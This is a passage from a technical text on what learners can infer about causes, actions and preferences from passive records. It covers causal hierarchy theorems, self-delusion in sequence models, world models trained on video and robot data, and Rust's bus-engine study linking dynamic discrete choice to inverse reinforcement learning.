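*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) argues that questions about interventions cannot be answered from statistical data alone, so even a cleverer learner could not solve the clinic example that way. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim.

They describe a world as a *structural causal model*. Each recorded variable has a function that sets its value from other recorded variables and unrecorded background factors, and the background factors have a probability distribution. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Such a model can be used to answer questions at the three levels of a hierarchy proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Seeing is about how often things occur together in the record, doing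 is about what would occur after an intervention, and imagining is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen.

A higher level *collapses* into a lower one if every model that matches the true model on the lower level also matches it on the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the probability of a collapse is zero for a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution. Doing never collapses into seeing, because for every structural causal model there is another that produces the same record but implies a different result for some intervention.

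Suppose one recorded variable affects another, as when a treatment affects recovery. Now imagine a rival world where each patient gets a card from a deck, and the card determines everything recorded about them, including treatment and recovery. With the right mix of cards, this world produces an identical record. But changing a patient's treatment by hand would change nothing else in it, because recovery depends only on the card.

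The remaining case is a world where no recorded variable affects any other. Suppose half the patients are treated, and recovery is 50% among both the treated and the untreated. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival world with the same record in which treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. In that world, the drug would cure a quarter of all patients, but none of them ever get it. So a lack of correlation doesn't prove that an action has no effect.

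Similarly, experimental results can leave questions at the level of imagining unanswered, such as whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have lived without it. Suppose half of each group in a randomised trial recovers and the other half dies. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have recovered. A relative therefore can't learn from the trial whether the drug caused a particular patient's death.

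Bareinboim and colleagues argue that inferring the effects of actions from observations requires a causal premise that the observations don't supply. They warn against reading their theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Statisticians who don't start from Pearl's hierarchy also accept the need for such a premise. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define their subject as the science of the consequences of interventions, which needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

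### When a model starts to act

A hidden common cause creates a further problem when a model that has predicted other people's actions begins to choose its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analysed this problem for *sequence models*, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as language models do.

They use a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model trained on a record of these games, without the expert's information, predicts them as well as a spectator can. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert has opened a box, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

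Now the model plays. Its input contains nothing about where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by opening each box with probability one half. Suppose it opens box 1. This action is added to the history, and in the record, opening box 1 is always followed by a prize, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, even though the real chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, in which the model treats its own arbitrary choice as if it came from someone who knew where the prize was.

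If θ is the position of the prize and a is the chosen box, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ)

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

When the expert chooses an action, the calculation includes the factor P(a | θ), because the choice is evidence about what the expert knew. This factor must be removed when the model chooses, because the model's action is an intervention and the model can learn only from what happens afterward.

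A harder version uses a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best, then pulls arm 3 and loses. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall to about 8%. If the model also counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 33% despite the loss. Ortega and colleagues found that a model updating this way settled on a wrong arm in two of three simulated runs of twenty rounds. In one of those two runs, it pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times and won only five of the twenty rounds. With the correction, the model spent most of the last ten rounds on the best arm in all three runs.

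The correction requires knowledge of what causes what, and the sequence doesn't provide it. If opening a box made the prize appear there, the confident prediction would be right. An expert present during training can solve the problem. The model acts, the expert says at each step what they would have done, and the model learns from that answer. A log of old demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the model opens box 1 in a game where the expert opened box 2, the rest of that game's log no longer applies, and another logged game that starts with box 1 may have had the prize in a different box. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data wouldn't fix this, since even a log of every possible sequence would have the same defect. In 2021 they called learning an adaptive policy from such logs an open problem.

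They also warn that if a model's output goes back into its training data, relearning will confirm its delusions. Hibbard wants his acting agent to relearn regularly, so its record would have to mark which actions the agent took.

Self-delusion is most dangerous where people act on things that no sensor picks up, and it matters less often when the observations reveal more. If the boxes were made of glass, the model would have the same information as the expert, and the two formulas would give the same prediction. Similarly, detailed video of a kitchen might show the exam timetable on the fridge.

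### Getting the answer back

Randomising the action is the most direct solution. If the clinic's staff flip a coin for each patient, mild and severe cases fall about equally into both groups. A useful drug still gives 80% recovery with treatment and 40% without, but a useless one now gives 60% in both groups. With 100 treated patients, the recovery rate has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so a useless drug would reach 80% only if chance pushed the rate four standard deviations above 60%.

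Hibbard's assumption of uniformly random actions would have the same effect, since a random choice shares no cause with its outcome. A surrogate could get some of this benefit without behaving absurdly. When it judged two actions about equally good, such as a reminder at 7:10 or one at 7:15, it could choose between them at random and record the probabilities. But the results would cover only those two actions, and wouldn't show the effect of a reminder at three in the morning.

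Another cure is to record what the actor knew. If severity is the only common cause, a learner can calculate the recovery rate within each kind of patient and then average over the whole population:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(severity) · P(recovery | drug, severity)

This fails in the clinic as described, because the staff treat every mild case and no severe one. The notes would contain no treated severe patients, so the formula requires a recovery rate that nobody has observed. Recording the hidden cause has changed the problem into a gap in coverage.

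The formula works if the staff make occasional mistakes, which makes their clinic easier to learn from than one whose staff never make any. Suppose they misjudge one in ten mild cases and one in ten severe cases, for reasons unrelated to the patient's chances of recovery. With a useless drug, 76% of the treated and 44% of the untreated recover, so the drug still looks good overall. But 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases recover, with or without the drug. Averaging the two groups gives 60% either way, so the apparent benefit disappears.

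A surrogate is a program, so its designers can log every input it receives. People are much harder to record. A camera can film a doctor glancing at a patient but cannot capture what the doctor concludes, and she may be unable to put it into words.

Sometimes chance decides who gets treated, as a coin flip would, in what researchers call a *natural experiment*. Say a lorry breaks down and the clinic has no drug for a month. Before the shortage, half of the patients took the drug and 80% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the rest, so overall recovery was 60%. If the drug caused the difference, overall recovery will drop to 40% during the shortage. If the drug does nothing, it will stay at 60%. An observing agent could find many such episodes in a large record, but it would still have to assume that the shortage affected recovery only through the drug. If an epidemic caused both the shortage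 and an influx of severe cases, recovery would fall even if the drug were useless. The record may help the agent check this assumption but can rarely prove it.

Prior knowledge of the causal structure can also be enough. Researchers draw this structure as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Bareinboim and colleagues describe rules, known as the *do-calculus*, for working out from the graph whether a record determines the effect of an intervention. The order of events in an interaction history provides some of the graph, because effects don't precede their causes. But when one event precedes another, an earlier hidden cause could still have produced both.

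Some methods try to learn parts of the graph from the record. Many of them assume *faithfulness*, which means roughly that variables look independent only when the causal structure makes them so, and not because effects happen to cancel out. The world where the drug misses exactly the patients it would cure breaks this assumption. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) observes that researchers justify some causal assumptions by expert knowledge, and others because they exclude only a negligible part of the space of possible models. The second justification is weaker when people are involved, because they adjust their behaviour on purpose and can produce exact cancellations that would be rare if the numbers were set at random. For example, if a parent sets a thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees in all weathers, the record shows no relation between the heating and the temperature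 of the room.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after someone changes its environment. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, which cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients but must still judge who is at risk.

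In their setting, the agent makes a single decision, and a known utility function scores it. The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the score, as with a forecast or a diagnosis. The experimenter can change any variable in the environment by a fixed rule, such as holding it at one value or flipping yes to no. The experimenter can also mix such changes at random and hide some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows which change is in force. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible under that change.

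Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all such tasks, an agent whose regret never exceeds δ must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. More precisely, anyone who knew the agent's policy under all these changes could calculate the model from it. For small δ, the possible error in the model is proportional to δ. If the agent has no regret, its policy determines the causal graph and all the probabilities exactly. They also proved that a good causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

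The calculation finds the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates it with a choice between two treatments, to which numbers are added here. Suppose an infection is either bacterial or viral, and the agent scores a point for naming the matching treatment. With probability α, the experimenter makes the infection bacterial, and otherwise leaves it alone. If a share p of infections are naturally bacterial, the share becomes α + (1 − α)p. A perfect agent switches to the bacterial treatment when this passes one half, so if it switches at α = 0.375, its estimate of p must be 0.125/0.625, or 20%. Repeating this with other changes recovers the rest of the model. The method works only because the utility function is known. As Levine notes, many combinations of goal and model can fit the same behaviour, so recovering both requires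 further assumptions.

The theorem assumes an agent that already copes with the interventions, so it does not show that a learner will acquire a causal model just by getting good enough at prediction. Two forecasters at the clinic could each use a different one of the two models of the drug. Forecasting recovery is a decision of the kind the theorem covers, and both do it perfectly. If a new director then orders the staff to treat everyone, one of the forecasters will be wrong by 20 percentage points, and nobody could have told which one from their earlier performance.

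Richens and Everitt acknowledge that if the training data don't identify the causal model, an agent can't learn it and so can't adapt in this way. The theorem is therefore mainly a limit on passive learners. If a record fits several different causal models, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes, however large the network. A passive learner might still succeed through a lucky guess or built-in assumptions that happen to be true.

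The theorem also doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent. Levine points out that it concerns the model implied by the agent's responses, which need not exist as a separate part of the agent. The original version also doesn't cover decisions whose effects pass through the environment, such as giving a spoken reminder. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to these, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the result "even under mediation". Levine also describes a follow-up about agents that pursue long chains of goals, in which the agent's policy alone is enough to work out how its actions change the environment. These extensions still assume an agent that succeeds at a wide range of tasks.

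Hibbard's observing agent makes no decisions, so the theorem does not apply until someone connects an acting agent to its model. If that acting agent then did well under many different interventions, its designers could infer that the model was roughly causal. But this test requires letting the agent act before the model is known to be good, which the observing stage was meant to prevent.

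## Systems trained by watching: language models, game players and robots

The proofs about coverage and hidden causes describe what a record cannot guarantee, but they don't show how much a trained system learns from records in practice. Researchers have tested this with causal puzzles, computer games and robot arms. In most of these experiments the learner chose none of the actions in its training data, as Hibbard requires of an observing agent. But every system that went on to control something needed a record of somebody's actions, a chance to act, or both, in addition to any footage.

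### Learning to experiment from a record

Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert that is given a new system of five variables, A to E, in every episode. Some variables influence others, with strengths that change between episodes, and random noise affects them all. The expert sets each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and sees how the others respond. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention. The agent takes no part in this and learns to give a high probability to whatever the expert did next, a method called *behavioural cloning*.

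The experiments are easy to copy because they follow nearly the same routine every time. The expert's final choice is harder to copy because it depends on a causal structure that differs between episodes, but the record includes the experimental results needed to predict it. If setting A to 4 raises E by 2, and setting D to 4 raises it by 6, a reader can tell that the expert will choose D. With enough varied examples, a learner can learn to make the same inference for new systems. In the game with the prize and the frog, by contrast, the expert acted on knowledge that the record left out, and imitation led to delusions.

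The new causal links that the agent found in the test episodes ran from D to E. During training, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though a shared cause could make them rise and fall together. In the test episodes, E depended mostly on D, and the agent's choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as picking the variable most correlated with the goal.

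This required varied training data. The main training set covered 1,277 causal structures. When trained on only 428, the agent handled new causal links less well, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of memorising its training examples.

The agent also had to act at test time. When the team replaced the experiments with samples from the undisturbed system, in both training and testing, the agent's reward fell sharply, though the samples still helped. An observing agent could therefore learn from such records how to design an experiment with the daughter's blinds, but someone in the family would have to flip the coin and carry out the experiment.

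Another set of tests used objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these properties determines which object earns a reward. The agent isn't told which property it is, but can transform objects to find out. Agents learned to do this much better if they also had to predict sentences explaining each result, for example that shape mattered and the chosen object was the only square one. In one version, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards couldn't show which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and likewise for texture.

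The explanations supplied a causal premise that the rewards lacked. An observing agent would hear plenty of explanations, since people often talk about why they do things. But people's explanations can be wrong, as with the men who justified choosing a photograph they had turned down. These agents followed whichever explanation they received, and a learner that relies on what people say about causes will pick up their mistakes.

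The team also tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained only to predict text. They described four example games in words and then presented a new one. Only two of the three properties decided the reward in the examples, and the third decided it in the new game. Chinchilla did well on such games if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and badly otherwise.

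The choice of examples also mattered in a variation where the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right property. Texture came last in the expert's order, so the examples Chinchilla saw before a game about texture never showed the expert testing texture. Chinchilla did drastically worse on those games, a small example of a gap in coverage.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental when someone else reads them. The internet contains many reports of interventions and their results, so a language model's training data are only partly observational. This is a fair reply to the claim that such models can learn only correlations. It is less informative about how far the skill extends, because the systems in these tests had few variables, no feedback loops and few possible actions.

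### Guessing the missing keystrokes

An online video of someone playing Minecraft shows the screen but not the keys the player presses. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) filled in the missing actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. They paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse, and trained the model on the resulting 1,962 hours of play.

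Inferring an action afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If the view swings to the left, the player moved the mouse to the left, but predicting the swing requires some idea of what the player wants. On play outside its training data, the inverse model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video with inferred actions, then trained a second model to imitate the players. In a smaller test, logged play beyond about 100 hours brought little or no further benefit. The team estimated that the logs they actually needed cost about $2,000.

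The second model learned to fell trees, make planks and build crafting tables without playing the game during training. It acts twenty times a second and has to attack a tree about sixty times in a row to get one log, so pressing buttons at random practically never works. The model built only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, against 5.44 for the paid players, and got no further towards better tools.

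Baker and colleagues wanted the model to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than twenty minutes. To learn this, the model had to play the game itself. It played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, with rewards for every item needed along the way. That is roughly 200,000 hours of play, about three times as many hours as the video.

A model that started from scratch earned almost no reward. One that started as an imitator of the videos learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but not to smelt the iron, probably because the imitator almost never did so by chance. The videos did show players smelting iron, but watching them was not enough for the model to use the skill when needed. The team got past this point by first having the model imitate more videos of the early game. It then made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People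 with the same goal and time limit made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The imitator is a policy, so it couldn't serve as an observing agent's report. It gives the probability of a player's next key but doesn't predict what the game would do if the player pressed a different one. Its prediction scores were a poor guide to its skill. Its error on the paid players' games began to rise after seven passes through the training videos, but its results in the game did not get worse.

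### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot arm

Assran and colleagues at Meta built a world model called V-JEPA 2. In the first stage of training, on a million hours of internet video, it hides patches of a clip and predicts what belongs there. A network called the *encoder* turns each patch into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and the system predicts these numbers rather than the pixels. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

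The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on the 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The encoder had trained on more than 16,000 times as many hours of video. The predictor uses the encoded camera picture, the gripper's position and a movement to predict the encoding of the next frame.

Assran and colleagues describe the robot recordings as "unlabeled", and *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, repeats the description. "Unlabeled" here means that the recordings don't include rewards, task names or any mark of success, but they do include the gripper's position, orientation and opening in every frame. The team calculated the actions from the changes between frames.

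To use the model, a researcher supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner tries hundreds of movements in the model and compares each predicted encoding with the encoding of the goal picture. It keeps the best candidates, samples new ones near them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. The model did this in two labs that contributed no training data.

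Assran and colleagues compared their system with Octo, a policy that its developers had trained on more than a million robot recordings. They trained Octo further to imitate the whole collection from which their own 62 hours came. The success rates below are averages over ten trials in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
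| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but twenty trials leave a lot of room for luck. The arm succeeded at picking up and placing the box more often than at just grasping it. For the longer tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, as well as the final goal, so the model didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

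Training on more video doesn't guarantee better robot control. Cosmos, a model that generates video, had learned from 20 million hours of video before the team trained it further on robot data. In one lab, it reached a position in 80% of trials but grasped the cup in none and the box in 20%, and it never completed a pick-and-place. It needed four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it had only a tenth as many candidates to try. The survey cites follow-up research that attributes the success of models like V-JEPA 2 to giving them actions as input and having them predict encodings instead of pixels.

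The model's failures show what it had not learned from the footage. The base of the robot was often out of view, so the picture didn't determine which way the arm would go when told to move along a given axis. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The model's errors also accumulated when it predicted from its own predictions, which made long plans unreliable. And because large movements were rare in the recordings, the researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres. This kept the planner within the range of movements the recordings covered, but it also meant the planner could never try larger movements that might have worked better.

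Hidden causes had little effect here. The people who steered the arm by remote control for the recordings had reasons for each movement, but an arm responds to a command in much the same way whatever the reason. A person's response to a reminder can differ depending on why it was sent.

### Inventing the missing actions

The 62 hours of data is a small amount, and it covers only one kind of robot. Most of the world's video shows people, animals and machines whose movements nobody has logged. *Latent-action models*, which *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) reviews, are meant to fill this gap by creating codes for the missing actions.

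Such a model has two parts, which learn together. If s is the encoding of a frame, the first part is an inverse model that compares two successive frames and produces a code z:

z = g(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The second part predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code:

ŝₜ₊₁ = p(s₀, …, sₜ, z)

Training reduces the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. If a hand moves left in many videos, the inverse model can encode that movement more efficiently by using similar codes for it in all of them.

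The inverse model receives the next frame, which the code will be used to predict, so it could copy the whole frame into the code. Designers therefore limit how much information a code can hold, and many do this by choosing the code from a short fixed list. A list of sixteen codes carries at most four bits per step. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with continuous codes limited by added noise or by a penalty for using many non-zero numbers. On ordinary online video, a model using the fixed list predicted little better than one with no codes. The continuous codes could represent a man walking into a room, and the researchers could apply that code to a different video to make someone walk into that scene.

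Even if the codes are good, a robot can't use them until they are matched to motor commands. Suppose code 3 goes with hands moving left and code 7 with hands moving right. If we swap the two numbers in both parts of the model, its predictions stay the same, so no amount of video can determine which code belongs to which motor command. Someone has to record real commands together with the frames before and after them, and then fit a mapping from commands to codes.

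The translation also keeps the planner from choosing events it doesn't control, because the planner must search among real commands. A code describes a change in the picture, whatever caused it. If a planner could choose any code, it might plan for a visitor to walk in and pick up the cup, which no command to the arm can bring about. But a translation fitted on one robot may not work elsewhere. *Olaf-World* (2026) reports that training on separate clips doesn't by itself make a code mean the same thing in different environments, and that codes can capture irrelevant background changes that happen to accompany actions.

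### The case for video alone, and against it

Garrido and colleagues have perhaps the strongest result for learning usable dynamics from video. They trained a world model only on natural video, then trained a small network to translate known commands into the model's codes. With this network, the model planned robot manipulation and navigation about as well as models that had learned from action-labelled data for those tasks. Because the codes were not tied to a particular body, they mostly captured movement at a certain place in the picture relative to the camera, which was enough for the translation to work. *OneLA* (2026) applies the same approach to a wider range of videos, using a small network to turn the native controls of labelled clips into codes for one shared model.

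These results support the claim that video can teach a system most of how scenes change, but that the system still needs a modest amount of labelled data to connect this knowledge to controls. Earlier systems needed a similar step. According to *RepWAM* (2026), one of them, LAPO, learned behaviour in invented codes and then adapted it with limited supervision or reward.

Meta's own successor to V-JEPA 2 instead increased the amount of robot data more than a hundredfold. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept a frozen video encoder but trained the predictor on 6,692 hours of actions from twelve kinds of robot. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters. On a real arm, given only a picture of the final result, it grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50% and completed a pick-and-place in 27%. V-JEPA 2 had a higher pick-and-place success rate, but it was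 also given pictures of the intermediate steps.

Zholus and colleagues also measured how prediction error falls as training uses more computation. Their best-fitting curve was

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where L is the error, C is the number of calculations in training, and E is a floor that more computation can't get below. They fitted the other letters to the data. The curve for models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger ones closely. It also indicated that the largest models were already near the floor for their data and training method, so more computation alone would bring little further improvement.

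Some abilities needed much more training computation than others. In a simulated kitchen, even small models could move the arm to a position. Moving it while holding an object took about three times as much computation, and getting around an obstacle took about ten times as much. No model could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10²² calculations, a hundred times as many as moving the arm to a position needed. On the real arm, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they had picked up. The models first learned how a command moves the arm, and only much later how the arm affects other things, which is usually what matters for planning.

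The training method mattered as well as the amount of training. When the models had practised predicting only two steps from their own predictions, small ones often beat large ones on the obstacle task. After practice with ten steps, the large models did better. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) also found that design mattered. On four families of robot-arm tasks, a V-JEPA 2.1 model succeeded 35.2% of the time. Replacing only its predictor raised this to 58.3%, and a version that organises its predictions around objects reached 86.1%. All of these comparisons used predictors trained on robot recordings.

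For RoboJEPA, a leading group started with an encoder trained on enormous amounts of video and still chose to learn the effects of actions from thousands of hours of recorded actions. This doesn't prove that 62 hours were too few, because Zholus and colleagues varied the size and training of their models but not the hours of robot data. It is still a point in favour of the surrogates in Hibbard's design. A record that includes the surrogates' actions would give an observing agent the connection between commands and results that latent-action models have to add afterwards.

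### Predicting what a cook does next

A robot arm is a much simpler subject than a family, but Assran and colleagues also tested V-JEPA 2 on people, using 100 hours of video filmed from the cook's point of view in 45 kitchens. The model was given a clip that ended one second before an action began and had to predict the action, such as washing the sink. To do this, it needed another small network, trained on clips that human annotators had labeled with a verb and a noun.

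The dataset has 3,568 different actions. Averaged across the kinds of action, the model's five best guesses included the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Some wrong guesses were sensible. In one clip, the model predicted that the cook would put down a packet of spices, but the packet contained tea. The model was less accurate when predicting more than one second ahead, and the researchers don't know how well it would work outside kitchens.

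This is closer to what an observing agent would have to do, but the annotations record only what the cook did. Washing the sink gets the same label whether the cook likes a clean kitchen or wants to avoid an argument, and the model scores equally well in both cases.

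## Harold Zurcher's bus engines: inferring preferences from choices

Labeling a cook's next action doesn't involve explaining why she washes the sink, but modeling her values does. That requires a theory of how wants lead to actions, which can then be used to infer wants from actions. Economists have had such theories for decades. In one of the best-known examples, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, John Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. As an engine ages, it costs more to run and is more likely to fail, but replacing it early wastes money. Zurcher weighed these costs every month, and Rust tried to infer from his decisions how large Zurcher thought they were.

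### Ten years of odometer readings

Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. The records contain a monthly odometer reading for each bus and a diary of repairs, including 124 engine replacements. On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after more than five years and 200,000 miles, but some engines lasted only about 83,000 miles and others 387,000. Rust fitted his model to the 104 most recently bought buses, for which he also knew the cost of the work. In 1985, replacing an engine cost $8,062 on average, nearly all of it parts and labour for the overhaul.

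We can learn something about running costs even from simple averages. Replacing an engine cost about a quarter more on the newer buses than on those from 1975, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust inferred that the newer buses' running costs probably rose faster with mileage. This inference works only if Zurcher knew what he was doing. Rust defended that assumption by pointing out that Zurcher had more than twenty years' experience and good reasons to want to keep his job.

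In the model, Zurcher sees how many miles a bus has run since its engine was last replaced, and either keeps the engine or replaces it. Keeping it has a monthly cost that rises with mileage and covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill the company would lose if the bus broke down. Replacing it has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero.

If nothing else mattered, Zurcher would replace every engine of a given type at the same mileage, and he plainly didn't. Rust therefore added to each option an amount that Zurcher knows about each month but the record omits. It might reflect a strange noise in the engine or a free afternoon in the workshop. If these amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of action a in state s is

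P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The reward r is minus the cost, s′ is next month's state, and β is the discount factor, written as γ in earlier formulas. Q is the value of an action, including its later consequences. V is the value of being able to choose in a given state, averaged over the unrecorded amounts. Computer scientists call the rule for P a *softmax*. With two options, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen if its Q is one unit higher and a 99% chance if its Q is five units higher.

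To estimate the costs, Rust's program starts with a guess, works out the best replacement policy for those costs, and calculates the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions under that policy. It then adjusts the guess and repeats the calculation until no further adjustment raises that probability.

### The price of looking ahead

Rust fixed the monthly discount factor, β, in advance at 0.9999, so a cost ten years away counts for 98.8% of the same cost today. For comparison, he also fitted the model with β at zero, which describes a man who cares only about the current month. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) prints Rust's estimates beside a replication. The table below converts the estimates for all 104 buses to dollars, using the average replacement cost.

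| | Looks ahead (β = 0.9999) | Ignores the future (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacement in the model's units | 9.76 | 7.31 |
| Value of one unit | $826 | $1,104 |
| Extra monthly running cost at 200,000 miles, compared with a new engine | $87 | $3,100 |

The two estimates of the running cost differ by a factor of about 36. A man who looks ahead can justify spending $8,062 by small savings over many years, but one who ignores the future would need to save a great deal this month. Both versions account for the same replacements, so a wrong assumption about Zurcher's patience leads to a wrong estimate of what he thinks a worn engine costs.

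The forward-looking version makes the record about 600 times as probable as the version that ignores the future, and Rust rejected the idea that Zurcher ignored the future. Ferrall found that the original program rounded mileages up when it should have rounded them down, but correcting this barely changed the comparison. The evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests, because for the 37 buses from 1975 alone it is about 6.5 to 1, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is also between two extreme values of β, and it would be harder to distinguish 0.9999 from, say, 0.99.

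The choice of β matters most when circumstances change. Suppose the company announces that it will scrap the whole fleet in a month. With the forward-looking estimates, the chance that Zurcher replaces an engine at 200,000 miles falls to about 1 in 15,000. With the other estimates, it stays at about 1 in 90, because in that model he never planned beyond the current month.

Rust also had to assume that Zurcher expected mileage to accumulate as it did in the record, and that the unrecorded amounts were independent from month to month. A strange noise that lasts until someone fixes it would violate the independence assumption. In the version shown here, he also assumed that the running cost rose in a straight line from zero. He treated the use of each bus as given, although the company moved its older buses to charter work and quieter routes, a third option besides keeping or replacing the engine.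 Rust acknowledged this and chose the simpler model because his data were limited.

### One model with two names

Economists call this kind of analysis *dynamic discrete choice*. Computer scientists later developed nearly the same mathematics under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. It infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a given reward function. Rust later co-wrote a survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026).

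The two fields use the reward for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under conditions that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for a comparison of years to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish drivers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated other taxes. It concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

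Computer scientists mostly want a reward they can give to a machine, because the reward for a task like scrambling an egg is hard to write down. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its reward function had 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

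The fields also explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In the computer science version, the person has no unrecorded reasons but gets a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable. This bonus is the *entropy* of the policy, −Σ P(a | s) log P(a | s), which is zero when the choice is certain and about 0.69 for a coin flip. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that when their scales match, the two versions give the same Q, the same policy and the same probability for every possible record, so we can't tell them apart from states and actions alone.

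The difference could matter to a machine meant to help Zurcher. Suppose he replaces an engine at 90,000 miles. On the economists' account, he has seen something that justifies replacing it, so the machine should defer to him. If the early replacement is instead a random choice, as the other account holds, the machine has little reason to copy it.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even with the right model of choice, behaviour does not determine the reward. Rawat and Rust trace this result to work in both fields, including papers by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999 and by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

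r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

It is as if the person received a payment on entering each state and paid it back on leaving. Over a whole history, the added terms are, on average,

−h(s₀) + βh(s₁) − βh(s₁) + β²h(s₂) − β²h(s₂) + …

Every term cancels except −h(s₀), and the person is already in s₀ before making any choice. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy under r is also the best under r′.

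The frequencies of the person's less common choices don't help either. The new value of an action is Q(s, a) − h(s), and h(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving the probabilities unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) also states the converse, that every reward producing the same softmax behaviour has this form if the discount factor and the workings of the environment are known.

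One reward in this family is the logarithm of each choice's observed probability. If the daughter skips breakfast on 90% of mornings, skipping gets a reward of log 0.9, or −0.11, and eating gets log 0.1, or −2.30. A softmax chooser with these rewards skips breakfast on 90% of mornings. This method fits any behaviour perfectly, but it only restates the behaviour as a reward.

### When replacement stops working

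A simplified garage shows how the ambiguity can cause harm. An engine is either new or worn. Keeping a new engine costs nothing, but half the time the engine becomes worn. Keeping a worn engine costs 2 and leaves it worn, while replacing an engine costs 5 and provides a new one. The discount factor β is 0.9. For the alternative reward, h is 0 for a new engine and −10 for a worn one.

| State and action | Next state | True reward | Alternative reward |
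|---|---|---|---|
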